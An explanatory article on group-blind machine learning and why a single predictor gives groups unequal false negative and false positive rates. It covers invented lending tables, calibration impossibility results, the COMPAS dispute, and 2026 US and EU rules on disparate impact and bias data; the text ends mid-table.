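# Group-blind learning and equal error rates across groups

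## What does it mean to ignore group membership, and why would a learner be made to?

Group-blind learning builds predictors that don't use the groups people belong to, such as their race, sex or dialect. In machine learning, a learner is a procedure that turns past cases with known outcomes into a rule for new cases. For example, it might turn a bank's old loans into a credit score, or a hospital's old patient records into a warning about who may fall ill. The rule is the predictor, and the facts it uses, such as income or blood pressure, are its features. A group-blind learner leaves group membership out of the features. Some papers use "group-unaware" or "attribute-blind" for the same thing, or "fairness through unawareness" when the writer presents blindness as what makes a predictor fair.

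Group-blind learning is fair in one sense, because two people with identical features get identical predictions whatever their group, but it does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. A lender that doesn't know applicants' races can still turn away creditworthy applicants of one race three times as often as those of another. Most research on the subject studies when this happens and whether letting the learner use group membership would prevent it.

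### Counting mistakes in two groups

Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and applies one rule to all of them without seeing which group each applicant belongs to. Applicants who would repay are the positive cases, and those who would default are the negative cases. The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 540 | 140 |
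| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 60 | 60 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 40 | 40 |
| Would default, refused | 360 | 760 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which is 60% in group A and 20% in group B. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the predictor marks negative. Here, 60 of the 600 people in group A who would have repaid were refused a loan (10%), as were 60 of the 200 in group B (30%). The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the predictor marks positive. Here, 40 of the 400 future defaulters in group A got a loan (10%), as did 40 of the 800 in group B (5%). The overall error rate is the share of all cases that the predictor gets wrong, which is 10% in both groups.

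So the lender makes exactly as many mistakes of each kind in group B as in group A, and anyone who checked only the overall error rate would find nothing amiss. The creditworthy members of group B have a different experience. One line of arithmetic connects the rates:

overall error rate = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group B, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. Because this rate depends on the base rate, groups with different base rates can have the same overall error rate but different false negative and false positive rates. Conversely, if the lender had a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, the overall error rate would be 8% in group A and 6% in group B.

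Equal opportunity means equal false negative rates across groups. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender in the table satisfies neither. Which standard matters depends largely on whom the errors harm. In lending, a false negative denies a deserving applicant a loan for a house or a business. In fraud detection, where "positive" means "suspected of fraud", a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

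Many predictors output a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or a no, and scores can be held to another standard, calibration. A score is calibrated if, among the people given score p, a share p turn out positive. Suppose the lender gives a score of 0.89 to everyone it approves and 0.10 to everyone it refuses. Across both groups together this is calibrated, to rounding, since 680 of the 760 approved applicants would repay, and 120 of the 1,240 refused. Group-wise calibration requires the same within each group, and this score fails because 93% of approved applicants in group A would repay but only 78% in group B. The score is therefore too high for group B's approved applicants, even though group B's good borrowers are wrongly refused three times as often as group A's.

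A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Claims about false negative rates in lending therefore depend on an estimate of what refused applicants would have done.

### Three points at which the group can enter

A group label records which group a person belongs to. Some papers call it the protected attribute, the sensitive attribute or the group context. It can be used in training, when the learner works out a rule from past cases, at prediction, when the predictor handles a new person, and at audit, when someone counts the mistakes in each group, as in the table.

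A group-aware predictor uses the group label when making each prediction, so a group-aware lender could set a lower approval threshold for group B than for group A. A learner that is blind at decision time trains with group labels but predicts without them. Such a lender might notice the 30% in its past data and search for a single rule for all applicants that reduces it. A learner that is blind throughout uses group labels neither in training nor in prediction, although it may still infer group membership from a proxy (a feature, such as a surname or postcode, that carries information about the group).

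None of these terms specifies whether an audit uses group labels. A lender that is blind throughout can keep the labels in a separate file, away from the people who build the model, and check the results against them every quarter. If the audit has no labels either, the two columns of the table become one, with a false negative rate of 15%. That rate describes neither group, and the 30% rate can't be recovered from it. Public argument about "colorblind" algorithms tends to treat these stages as one, but a person can consistently want the label left out of every decision and used in every audit.

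### Why anyone withholds the label

The most immediate reason is legal. Disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently because of their group, is illegal in many settings. In credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits it. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and in 1976 added race, color, national origin, religion, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. A lender who set a lower bar for group B would openly violate the Act. It is much less settled whether a lender that uses group labels only in training also violates it.

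The law is based on an old principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history should get the same answer, and they can check by comparing files. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which cases are alike. A short credit history may indicate risk in one group but only recent arrival in the country in another, so applicants from the two groups with identical files may not be equally likely to repay.

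Privacy can be a separate reason not to collect group labels, even for people who would be happy to see them used. Information about ethnicity, religion or health can hurt people if it leaks or is later used for another purpose. European law classes such information as "special categories" of personal data and restricts its use whatever the motive. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked that even the use of such data to find and correct bias in AI be strictly necessary, narrow in scope and well safeguarded (National Law Review, 2026).

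Often, though, the group label is missing because nobody collected it, sometimes as a matter of policy. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) guide to its credit discrimination rules, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists a limit on collecting protected information among its topics, along with provisions for lenders' self-testing and for mandatory collection for monitoring. On May 1, 2026, the CFPB reduced the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, dropping prices, reasons for denial, and the finer categories of race and ethnicity. An auditor with only broad categories can't see a gap between two subgroups within one of them, and without the reasons for denial has less information to explain the gaps that do appear.

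### The quarrel over unequal results

Besides disparate treatment, US law recognizes claims of disparate impact, in which a plaintiff challenges a neutral-looking policy that falls more heavily on one group and has no legitimate justification. The Supreme Court accepted such claims for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and for housing in 2015. Blindness is a strong defense against a claim of disparate treatment, unless a lender chose its neutral policy for a discriminatory reason. It is hardly a defense against a claim of disparate impact, because such claims can be brought against neutral policies.

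These cases usually start from gaps in approval or hiring rates, and error rates come in at the justification stage. In the table, the approval rates are 58% and 18%. The lender would point out that this 40-point gap equals the gap in base rates, and the plaintiff would reply that nearly a third of group B's creditworthy applicants were denied loans.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that ended disparate-impact liability under the credit statute, contains the fullest recent account of the arguments on both sides. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

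Supporters of blindness in lending argued that the credit statute is meant to make lenders judge applicants without regard to race or sex. They said that if a lender can be sued whenever its results differ by group, its safest course is to consider race when designing its policies and adjust them until the results are equal, which is the conduct Congress meant to stop. Some went further and argued that such balancing violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Bureau also worried that lenders would drop cheaper or more inventive ways of judging credit because they could not predict the effect on each group. One industry commenter pointed out that lenders have every incentive to lend to anyone who will repay.

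For a lender that uses machine learning, developing a policy is more or less the same as training a model. Read literally, the Bureau's concern covers training, so it applies to a lender that ignores group membership at decision time as well as to one that is group-aware.

Opponents answered that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision, because discrimination can then occur without anyone intending it. They said the Bureau had given no examples of lenders taking race into account to avoid liability. Some added that credit, unlike college admissions, has no fixed number of places, so a loan to one applicant takes nothing from another. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, cites evidence that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of color more often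 than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income or loan size.

Neither side has all the evidence it needs. A gap in denials that remains after controlling for credit score and income is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure a false negative rate, which requires knowing who among the refused would have repaid. The incentive argument has a similar weakness. Lenders do want to find good borrowers, but the good borrowers they refuse never appear in their books, so market pressure is least reliable at discouraging this mistake. The lack of examples is a real gap in the Bureau's argument about race-conscious design, though some lenders now make the same complaint. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the industry's trade association is asking a federal court to strike down a state rule, arguing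 that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices. The association is a plaintiff, which is a reason to discount its claim.

I think the main question is whether, under an effects test, a lender can use group membership only for the audit. It must look at group membership to learn whether its policy disadvantages one group more than others, but what it does next is open. It might replace a pointless requirement with a better predictor of repayment, which nobody objects to, or, more controversially, tune the model until approval rates match across groups.

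### American law in 2026

Regulation B, which implements the credit statute, had included disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Bureau's final rule, published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21, deletes the effects test and adds a statement that the Act does not recognize one.

Under the Supreme Court's cases, antidiscrimination statutes support disparate-impact claims when their text refers to the consequences of an action, not only the actor's mindset, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. The housing statute ("otherwise make unavailable") and the employment statute both have such language. The Bureau argues that the credit statute does not, because it bars discrimination "on the basis of" race and other protected traits without mentioning effects. Opponents replied that the Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress wrote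 the credit statute. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and a provision that makes intent a factor in punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims. According to one commenter, the Ninth Circuit has held that it does, and two other appeals courts have assumed so without deciding.

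The same rule narrows special purpose credit programs, the one place where the statute had plainly allowed group-aware lending. Under these programs, lenders could reserve credit for people who would otherwise probably not get it, and could define the class by a shared characteristic. According to the CFPB's summary, that characteristic can no longer be race, color, national origin or sex.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first on May 27 in Washington, DC. In its announcement, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) called the rule a reversal of 50 years of protections. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule, and briefing runs to January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and the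 Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer, writing for one of the organizations that represent them, says they are challenging the end of disparate-impact liability, the limits on special purpose programs, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Bureau may well win there. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

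Other federal agencies have moved the same way. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. But the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision still stands, so a mortgage lender can face a disparate-impact claim under the housing statute, while a credit card issuer would face none under the Bureau's reading of the credit statute. State laws remain as well. Lenders who want to keep checking their results had asked the Bureau to confirm that they may still use proxies to estimate the make-up of their applicant pool. One industry commenter explained that other federal and state laws would still require lenders to consider the effects of their neutral policies. The rule has therefore weakened only one of a lender's reasons to audit its results.

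### European law in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act already let providers of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes credit scoring, process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organizations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The lawmakers reasoned that bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system, or in systems outside the high-risk class, and gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

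The permission has six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate. The organization must limit re-use of the data and protect them with strong security such as pseudonymization. It must control and document access, and must not share the data with other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and must record why it needed them. For the newly included organizations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and the Article specifically mentions systems whose outputs feed back into their later inputs. The Article does not require these organizations to look for bias.

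These conditions fit some uses of the label better than others. Detection covers audits, and correction can plausibly cover retraining a model with labels and then deploying it without them. A group-aware predictor needs the label of every new person for as long as it runs, which is hard to reconcile with an obligation to delete the data after the correction. The European permission therefore seems better suited to building predictors that are blind at decision time, though no court has yet ruled on this. The permission also solves a narrower problem than it might seem to, because sex and age are not special categories, and organizations never needed this particular permission to test for gaps between men and women.

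### Two separate questions

Arguments about blindness usually mix up whether a blind learner can reach equal error rates at all with whether seeing the group would help. Even if a blind learner can't reach them, seeing the group might not help.

For example, if the lender in the table were given group labels, it could lower the approval threshold for group B until that group's false negative rate fell from 30% to 10%, matching group A's. Unless the labels also helped it predict who would repay, it would have to approve more of the 800 future defaulters, which would raise group B's false positive rate. The lender would then satisfy equal opportunity, but it would lose money on the extra defaults, and some people in group B would have debts they could not pay. Whether that counts as help depends on which error rate we want to equalize, and on whether the labels add information about who will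 repay or only allow a different threshold.

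## Does one rule for everyone give every group the same error rates?

One rule for everyone usually gives groups different error rates, even when the learner has unlimited data and nobody wants to favor a group. In the simplest setting, the population is fixed, so new people come from the same mix as past cases, and the learner never sees anyone's group. Suppose there are enough past cases to determine, for every combination of features, the share of people with those features who turn out positive. A learner designed to maximize accuracy then predicts positive whenever that share is above one half.

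### When a blind rule makes equal errors

Some rules have the same error rates in every group because they ignore the person. A lender that refuses everyone has a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group. A lender that approves 70% of applicants at random has a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 70% in every group. Both rules satisfy equalized odds, but neither is useful. They also don't generally equalize the overall error rate. Refusing everyone is wrong for each person who would repay, and those people were 60% of group A and 20% of group B in the earlier lending table. A perfect predictor also satisfies equalized odds, since it makes no errors.

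A useful but imperfect group-blind rule has equal error rates when the groups have the same joint distribution of features and outcomes, meaning that every combination of the two is equally common in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, point out that any rule that does not use the group then meets every fairness criterion that compares the groups. They conclude that unfairness originates in the data and not in the algorithm. For blind rules, the differences do come from the data, but the choice of rule still affects how large they become.

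A group-blind rule can satisfy equalized odds even when the groups differ. For example, a disease may produce the same symptoms in two groups but be more common in one. Sick people look alike across the groups, and so do healthy people, so any blind rule based on symptoms misses the same share of the sick and flags the same share of the healthy in each group. The overall error rates can still differ because they depend on how common the disease is in each group. The same symptoms also imply a higher chance of illness in the group where the disease is more common, so knowing a patient's group would still help a doctor make an accurate diagnosis.

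### Groups with different spreads of risk

Now suppose the lender sorts applicants into three credit bands. In band 1, 20% of applicants would repay, in band 2, 60%, and in band 3, 90%. These figures are the same in both groups, but the groups are spread differently over the bands. With 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Band 1 (refused) | Band 2 (approved) | Band 3 (approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
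| Group A, would repay | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Group A, would default | 400 | 120 | 20 |
| Group B, would repay | 40 | 180 | 450 |
| Group B, would default | 160 | 120 | 50 |

In group A the lender refuses 100 of the 460 people who would repay, a false negative rate of 21.7%. In group B it refuses 40 of 670, or 6.0%. It lends to 140 of the 540 people in group A who would not repay, a false positive rate of 25.9%, and to 170 of 330 in group B, or 51.5%. The overall error rates are much closer, at 24% in group A and 21% in group B.

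Group-blind learning does not reduce accuracy here. The repayment rates in the three bands are 20%, 60% and 90% in both groups, so a group-aware learner trained for accuracy would make the same decisions. Changing the relative sizes of the groups would not change these decisions either, because the pooled repayment rates would stay the same.

The error rates differ because they are averages over groups that are spread differently across the bands. The lender refuses every good borrower in band 1, whatever their group, but that band holds more than a fifth of group A's good borrowers and only 6% of group B's. Most of group B's defaulters are in bands 2 and 3, where the lender approves everyone. To close the gaps, the lender would have to treat people in the same band differently by group, or find a group-blind rule that gives up some accuracy.

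When a decision has fixed costs and benefits, the best policy is to act on everyone whose risk is above some threshold. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) prove that this policy gives groups unequal false positive rates for almost every way risk could be distributed within them. "Almost every" has a technical meaning, roughly that a random draw would never hit an exception. The theorem is about exact equality, so it doesn't show whether the gaps are large enough to worry about.

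### Features that mean different things in different groups

A feature can also be related to the outcome in opposite ways in two groups. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) mentions having children, which goes with more time at work among men and less among women. An employer who used parenthood to predict working hours without knowing anyone's sex would average these two opposite patterns.

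In their worked example, a bank knows one feature of each person, x, which is 0 or 1. There are two groups, C and D, each split evenly between the two values. In group C, two thirds of the people with x = 0 would repay, and one third of the people with x = 1 would. In group D the figures are reversed. The bank loses more on a bad loan than it gains on a good one, so it lends only when the chance of repayment is at least 3/5.

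A group-aware bank lends to people in C with x = 0 and people in D with x = 1. Half of each group gets a loan, two thirds of the borrowers repay, and the false negative and false positive rates are one third in both groups. If the groups are equally large, half of the people with either value of x would repay. A blind bank therefore lends to nobody, because one half is below the 3/5 it requires. Both groups and the bank are worse off than under the group-aware rule, although the error rates are still equal across groups.

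The error rates stop being equal when one group is much smaller than the other. Let m be D's share of the applicants. Among people with x = 0, the share who would repay is (1 − m) × 2/3 + m × 1/3 = (2 − m)/3, and the blind bank uses this average for all of them.

| D's share of applicants | Pooled chance of repaying at x = 0 | Who gets a loan | Overall error rate in C | Overall error rate in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
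| 50% | 0.50 | Nobody | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 0.57 | Nobody | 50% | 50% |
| 15% | 0.62 | Everyone with x = 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 5% | 0.65 | Everyone with x = 0 | 33% | 67% |

Once D's share falls below a fifth, the average rises above 3/5 and the bank lends to everyone with x = 0. This is the right policy for C. In D it approves the half whose members mostly default and refuses the half whose members mostly repay, so D's false negative and false positive rates are both 67%, twice those in C and higher than the 50% a coin toss would give.

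The decisions change in one jump, but the score gets steadily worse for D as D's share of applicants shrinks. At x = 0, it overstates a D applicant's chance of repaying by 17 percentage points when D is half of applicants, by 28 points when D is 15% and by 32 points when D is 5%. This has little effect on the bank's overall error rate. When D is 5% of applicants, the rate is 35% for the blind bank and 33% for a group-aware bank, so an auditor without group labels would find little to object to.

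Strictly, the weight on each group is its share of the people with the same features, not its share of the whole population. If the bank also knew each applicant's postcode, and nearly all of D lived in a few postcodes, a blind learner with enough data could learn D's pattern in those postcodes. Postcode would then act as a proxy for group and undo part of the harm caused by blindness.

Giving the learner the group label can therefore distinguish the two causes. In the credit-band example, the label changes no decision of a learner trained for accuracy, while for C and D it removes the whole gap. Real populations usually have both causes to some degree.

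Real learners also have limited data and flexibility. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that if the permitted kind of model can't represent an accurate rule for some subgroup, unequal performance persists however much data there is. Than also argues that small groups do worse with limited data because the learner sees few examples of them. The argument is plausible, but the theorem offered for it is weak. It shows only that, for some population, the expected ratio between the two groups' error penalties is at least one quarter, which perfect equality (a ratio of one) also satisfies. A more useful result in the paper is that if the best possible rule still makes some errors on one group, any rule with equal overall error rates must have at least that much error in every group. In the credit-band example, equal overall error rates would mean raising group B's from 21% to at least 24%.

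### Why calibrated scores go with unequal errors

The best-known dispute over such gaps concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of those labeled high risk in each group went on to reoffend.

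Both were right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Her argument uses the precision of a predictor, which is the share of its positive predictions that turn out to be correct. Let p be a group's base rate. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

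The predictor correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who are truly negative, gives the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false negative and false positive rates can't both be equal, unless the predictor makes no false positives or finds no true positives. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Most of what ProPublica found therefore follows mathematically from these base rates and Northpointe's standard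 of equal precision.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for group-wise calibration, for truly positive people to have the same average score in both groups, and for truly negative people to have the same average score in both groups. Their proof is short. In a group of N people of whom μ are truly positive, calibration makes the scores add up to μ. If negative people average x and positive people average y, then

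(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Each group gives one such equation, and the same x and y must satisfy both. If the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations have the same solutions, and giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three requirements. A score that comes close to meeting all three requirements must also come close to one of these two special cases.

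In the credit-band example, the score is the chance of repaying in each band, and it is calibrated in both groups. Good borrowers have an average score of 0.63 in group A and 0.78 in group B, while defaulters average 0.31 and 0.45. No other calibrated score could equalize both averages across the groups, because their repayment rates differ (46% in A and 67% in B).

The theorem also applies to models that use group labels. Kleinberg and colleagues use a group-blind model, whose scores depend only on a person's features. But they observe that one can make the model group-aware by splitting every combination of features into two, one for each group, and the theorem still applies. A group-aware lender can equalize error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but it then gives up equal precision.

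The impossibility theorems are therefore not an argument against blindness in particular, and they don't excuse it when base rates are equal. Groups C and D both have a base rate of 50%, and the group-aware bank gives them calibrated scores and equal error rates at once, so the theorems don't explain the blind bank's results.

The conflict is much older than COMPAS. Matsui Smola and Smola trace it to debates over educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They consider three standards: scores have the same distribution in both groups, scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and a given score means the same in both groups. They prove that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score meets any two of these standards.

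There are a few ways around the conflict. One is to require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions based on them. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when this is possible. It sometimes is, because applying a threshold to calibrated scores does not guarantee equal precision. The same paper shows that equal error rates and equal precision can hold together if people change their behavior in response to the rule and the designer can also vary what is at stake for them, whereas the analysis here assumes a fixed population. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) constructs a case with a numerical rather than yes-or-no outcome in which an imperfect predictor is calibrated within groups and balanced across them even though the groups' averages differ. It also shows that a more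 accurate predictor has less total unfairness to divide among the competing standards.

### What ordinary training produces

Since calibration and equal error rates conflict, it matters which of them a learner ends up with when nobody asks for either. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, found that it ends up close to group-wise calibration. Their benchmark is the best possible group-aware score, which gives each person the true chance of a positive outcome given both features and group. This score is always calibrated within groups. When the learner minimizes squared error, the average calibration gap of any other score is at most

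4 × √(its average loss − the benchmark's average loss)

A score that predicts nearly as well as the benchmark must be nearly calibrated, whether or not it uses the group. Liu and colleagues break the gap between a score and the benchmark into three parts. One comes from imperfect training and another from a family of models that is too simple. More data and richer models can shrink both. The third comes from not using the group. It measures how much the true chance of a positive outcome varies between groups among people with the same features, and more data does not remove it.

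In the credit-band example the third part is zero. For groups C and D it is m(1 − m)/9, an average that is misleading because it shrinks as the scores for D get worse. As D's share falls from 50% to 5%, the average loss due to group-blindness falls from 0.028 to 0.005, while the error in D's scores nearly doubles. Correcting that error therefore improves average loss less and less as the error grows. Liu and colleagues also give a bound for a single group, but it divides the shortfall by the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is much weaker for small groups.

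They prove the opposite for equal error rates. Their measure is the separation gap, which is the average distance between the mean score of people with some outcome in one group and the mean score of everyone with that outcome. For the benchmark score it is at least

(share of the outcome's variance that the features and group leave unexplained) × (average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall base rate)

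With equally large groups, the calculation for the credit-band example gives 0.65 × 0.105, or about 0.068, which matches the actual gap. Any score that predicts nearly as well must have nearly as large a gap. More data therefore tends to improve calibration but can't remove the separation gap.

Their experiments support this. They trained a logistic regression model on the Adult dataset to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group variable made the score only slightly less calibrated, and the two groups' results still overlapped, within the margin of error, at every level of the score. As they added training data, the score came closer to meaning the same thing across groups, but the separation gap did not shrink. These results are reassuring about calibration only when the other features carry most of the information that the group variable would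 provide.

Ordinary training already produces calibrated scores, so the authors think calibration is an adequate standard only where one would trust ordinary training to be fair. Even a score that gave everyone their group's average outcome would be perfectly calibrated.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are often no sign of unfairness. On their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one threshold to everyone. Error rates then differ because risk is distributed differently across groups, as in the credit-band example. They call this the problem of infra-marginality. Fairness depends on whether people at the margin, just above or below the threshold, face the same standard, but error rates depend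 mostly on people far from the threshold.

In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk is above 25%, which amounts to accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. By that tradeoff, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. The court would then jail some white defendants with risks between 17% and 25% and release some Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%. To the extent that victims and offenders live in the same communities, Black communities would suffer more violent crime.

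They blurred the scores of Black defendants by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving everyone in a group its average score. As the scores became less accurate, fewer Black defendants exceeded the detention threshold and their false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than guessing. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the blurred score ranked the reoffender as riskier 57% of the time, compared with 76% before. A court could therefore pass a test of equal false positive rates by using less accurate information about Black defendants, and which of them it detained would depend largely on chance.

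Philosophers have argued from examples, without data, that one rule can give groups different error rates without being unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that a higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to the other one. In its example, a student named Filbert faces a 20% chance of error in either of two class sections, even though the sections' false positive rates differ. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports a similar case by the philosopher Hedden, in which one threshold applies to people in two rooms. The rooms' error rates will often differ, but nobody seems to have been wronged.

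The argument works for the credit-band example, since the lender refuses a good borrower in band 1 in either group. But it assumes that the estimated risks are right, which is doubtful in practice. Courts observe arrests rather than crimes, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that Black and white people who commit the same offense often face different chances of arrest, especially for minor drug crimes, so a model trained on arrests can overstate the risk of Black defendants. They recommend predicting violent offenses, where they expect less of this bias. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much of the gap between 21% and 12% reflects a difference in behavior.

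A group's spread of risk also depends on which features someone decided to measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that ignores income and credit history and judges applicants by zip code alone. If Black and white residents of each zip code default equally often, the bank's scores are calibrated and one threshold applies to everyone, yet the bank turns away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, a more accurate classifier has less infra-marginality, and that this also holds within each group. It is therefore fair to ask a lender that explains its gap in error rates by the spread of risk what it has done to measure risk better. Short of perfect prediction, better measurement can't close the gap entirely, because groups with different base rates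 have different distributions of risk whatever features are used.

Chouldechova answers that if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, then among people who would not have reoffended, the average penalty differs between groups by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and the mild penalty. One can accept that the court held every defendant to the same standard and still object that, among these people, one group gets harsher penalties on average. Corbett-Davies and Goel would reply that no court can identify these people in advance. But they allow different thresholds when the harms or benefits of a decision differ between groups, for example if detaining Black defendants does more social harm, or if lending more freely to one group would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

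There is a little evidence on how people judge such gaps. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-prediction systems for two racial groups. Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both groups when models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or when they had no information about separate models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to preserve the difference, and they accepted it more readily if the task seemed inherently harder for one group than if the data were biased or unbalanced. The study is weak evidence about what a refused borrower would accept, because participants rated accuracy rather than false negatives or false positives, and they came from a university engineering department's mailing lists, graduate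 dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn.

Even if the argument from infra-marginality succeeds against error-rate parity, it does not justify group-blind prediction. It requires the best available estimate of each person's risk, and Corbett-Davies and Goel say this may mean using group membership. When the blind bank turns away people in D who have a 67% chance of repaying and lends to others in D who have a 33% chance, it applies one threshold to a number that means different things for different people. Their principle rules that out as firmly as any rule about error rates would.

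## Can a rule trained with group labels but blind at decision time equalize error rates?

A rule trained with group labels but blind to them at decision time can equalize error rates, usually with some loss of accuracy. The loss depends mainly on how well the other features predict the group. If they predict it almost perfectly, the blind rule can do nearly everything a group-aware rule can. If they predict it only roughly, the blind rule may have to reject some of the best applicants in both groups.

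### How the best blind rule works

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derived the most accurate rule that keeps the gap in true positive rates between two groups under a chosen limit. A group's true positive rate is the share of its truly positive cases that the rule marks positive. It equals one minus the group's false negative rate, so closing the gap in one rate also closes the gap in the other.

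Let r(x) be the chance that an applicant with features x repays, and f(x) the chance that the lender approves such an applicant. Usually f(x) is 0 or 1, and a value in between means a lottery. Group A's true positive rate is the average of f(x) over A's good borrowers. The same number is also an average over all applicants, with each applicant weighted by the chance of being a good borrower from A. Subtracting the matching expression for B gives

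true positive rate of A − true positive rate of B = average over all applicants of f(x) × φ(x)

where φ(x) = r(x) × g(x) and

g(x) = P(A | x, repays) / P(A and repays) − P(B | x, repays) / P(B and repays)

The term g(x) measures what the features indicate about the group. Compared with good borrowers in general, those with features x are more likely to belong to A when g(x) is positive and to B when it is negative. If the features carry no information about the group, g(x) is zero.

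Approving someone avoids an error with probability r(x) and causes one with probability 1 − r(x), so on average it saves 2r(x) − 1 errors. With no constraint, the lender approves everyone for whom this is positive. To limit the gap, Hou and Zhang put a price λ on it, and the best rule approves when 2r(x) − 1 > λφ(x). Provided that 2 − λg(x) is positive, this is the same as

r(x) > 1 / (2 − λg(x))

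The multiplier λ is the smallest in absolute value that brings the gap within the limit. If λ is zero, the threshold is one half for everyone. Otherwise the threshold varies with g(x), so it depends on a guess about the person's group, and a more confident guess moves it further.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) present both blind and group-aware rules in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. The adjustment has the same form in both, but the blind rule uses the probability that a person belongs to a group, while the group-aware rule uses 1 if they belong and 0 if they don't. The group-aware rule also uses the group when estimating the chance of repaying.

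### The price in the credit-band example

In the credit-band example, the lender's most accurate rule approves bands 2 and 3. It makes 450 errors among the 2,000 applicants (22.5%), with false negative rates of 21.7% in group A and 6.0% in group B. The figures below come from applying Hou and Zhang's formula to these invented applicants, an example they don't use themselves.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 |
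|---|---|---|---|
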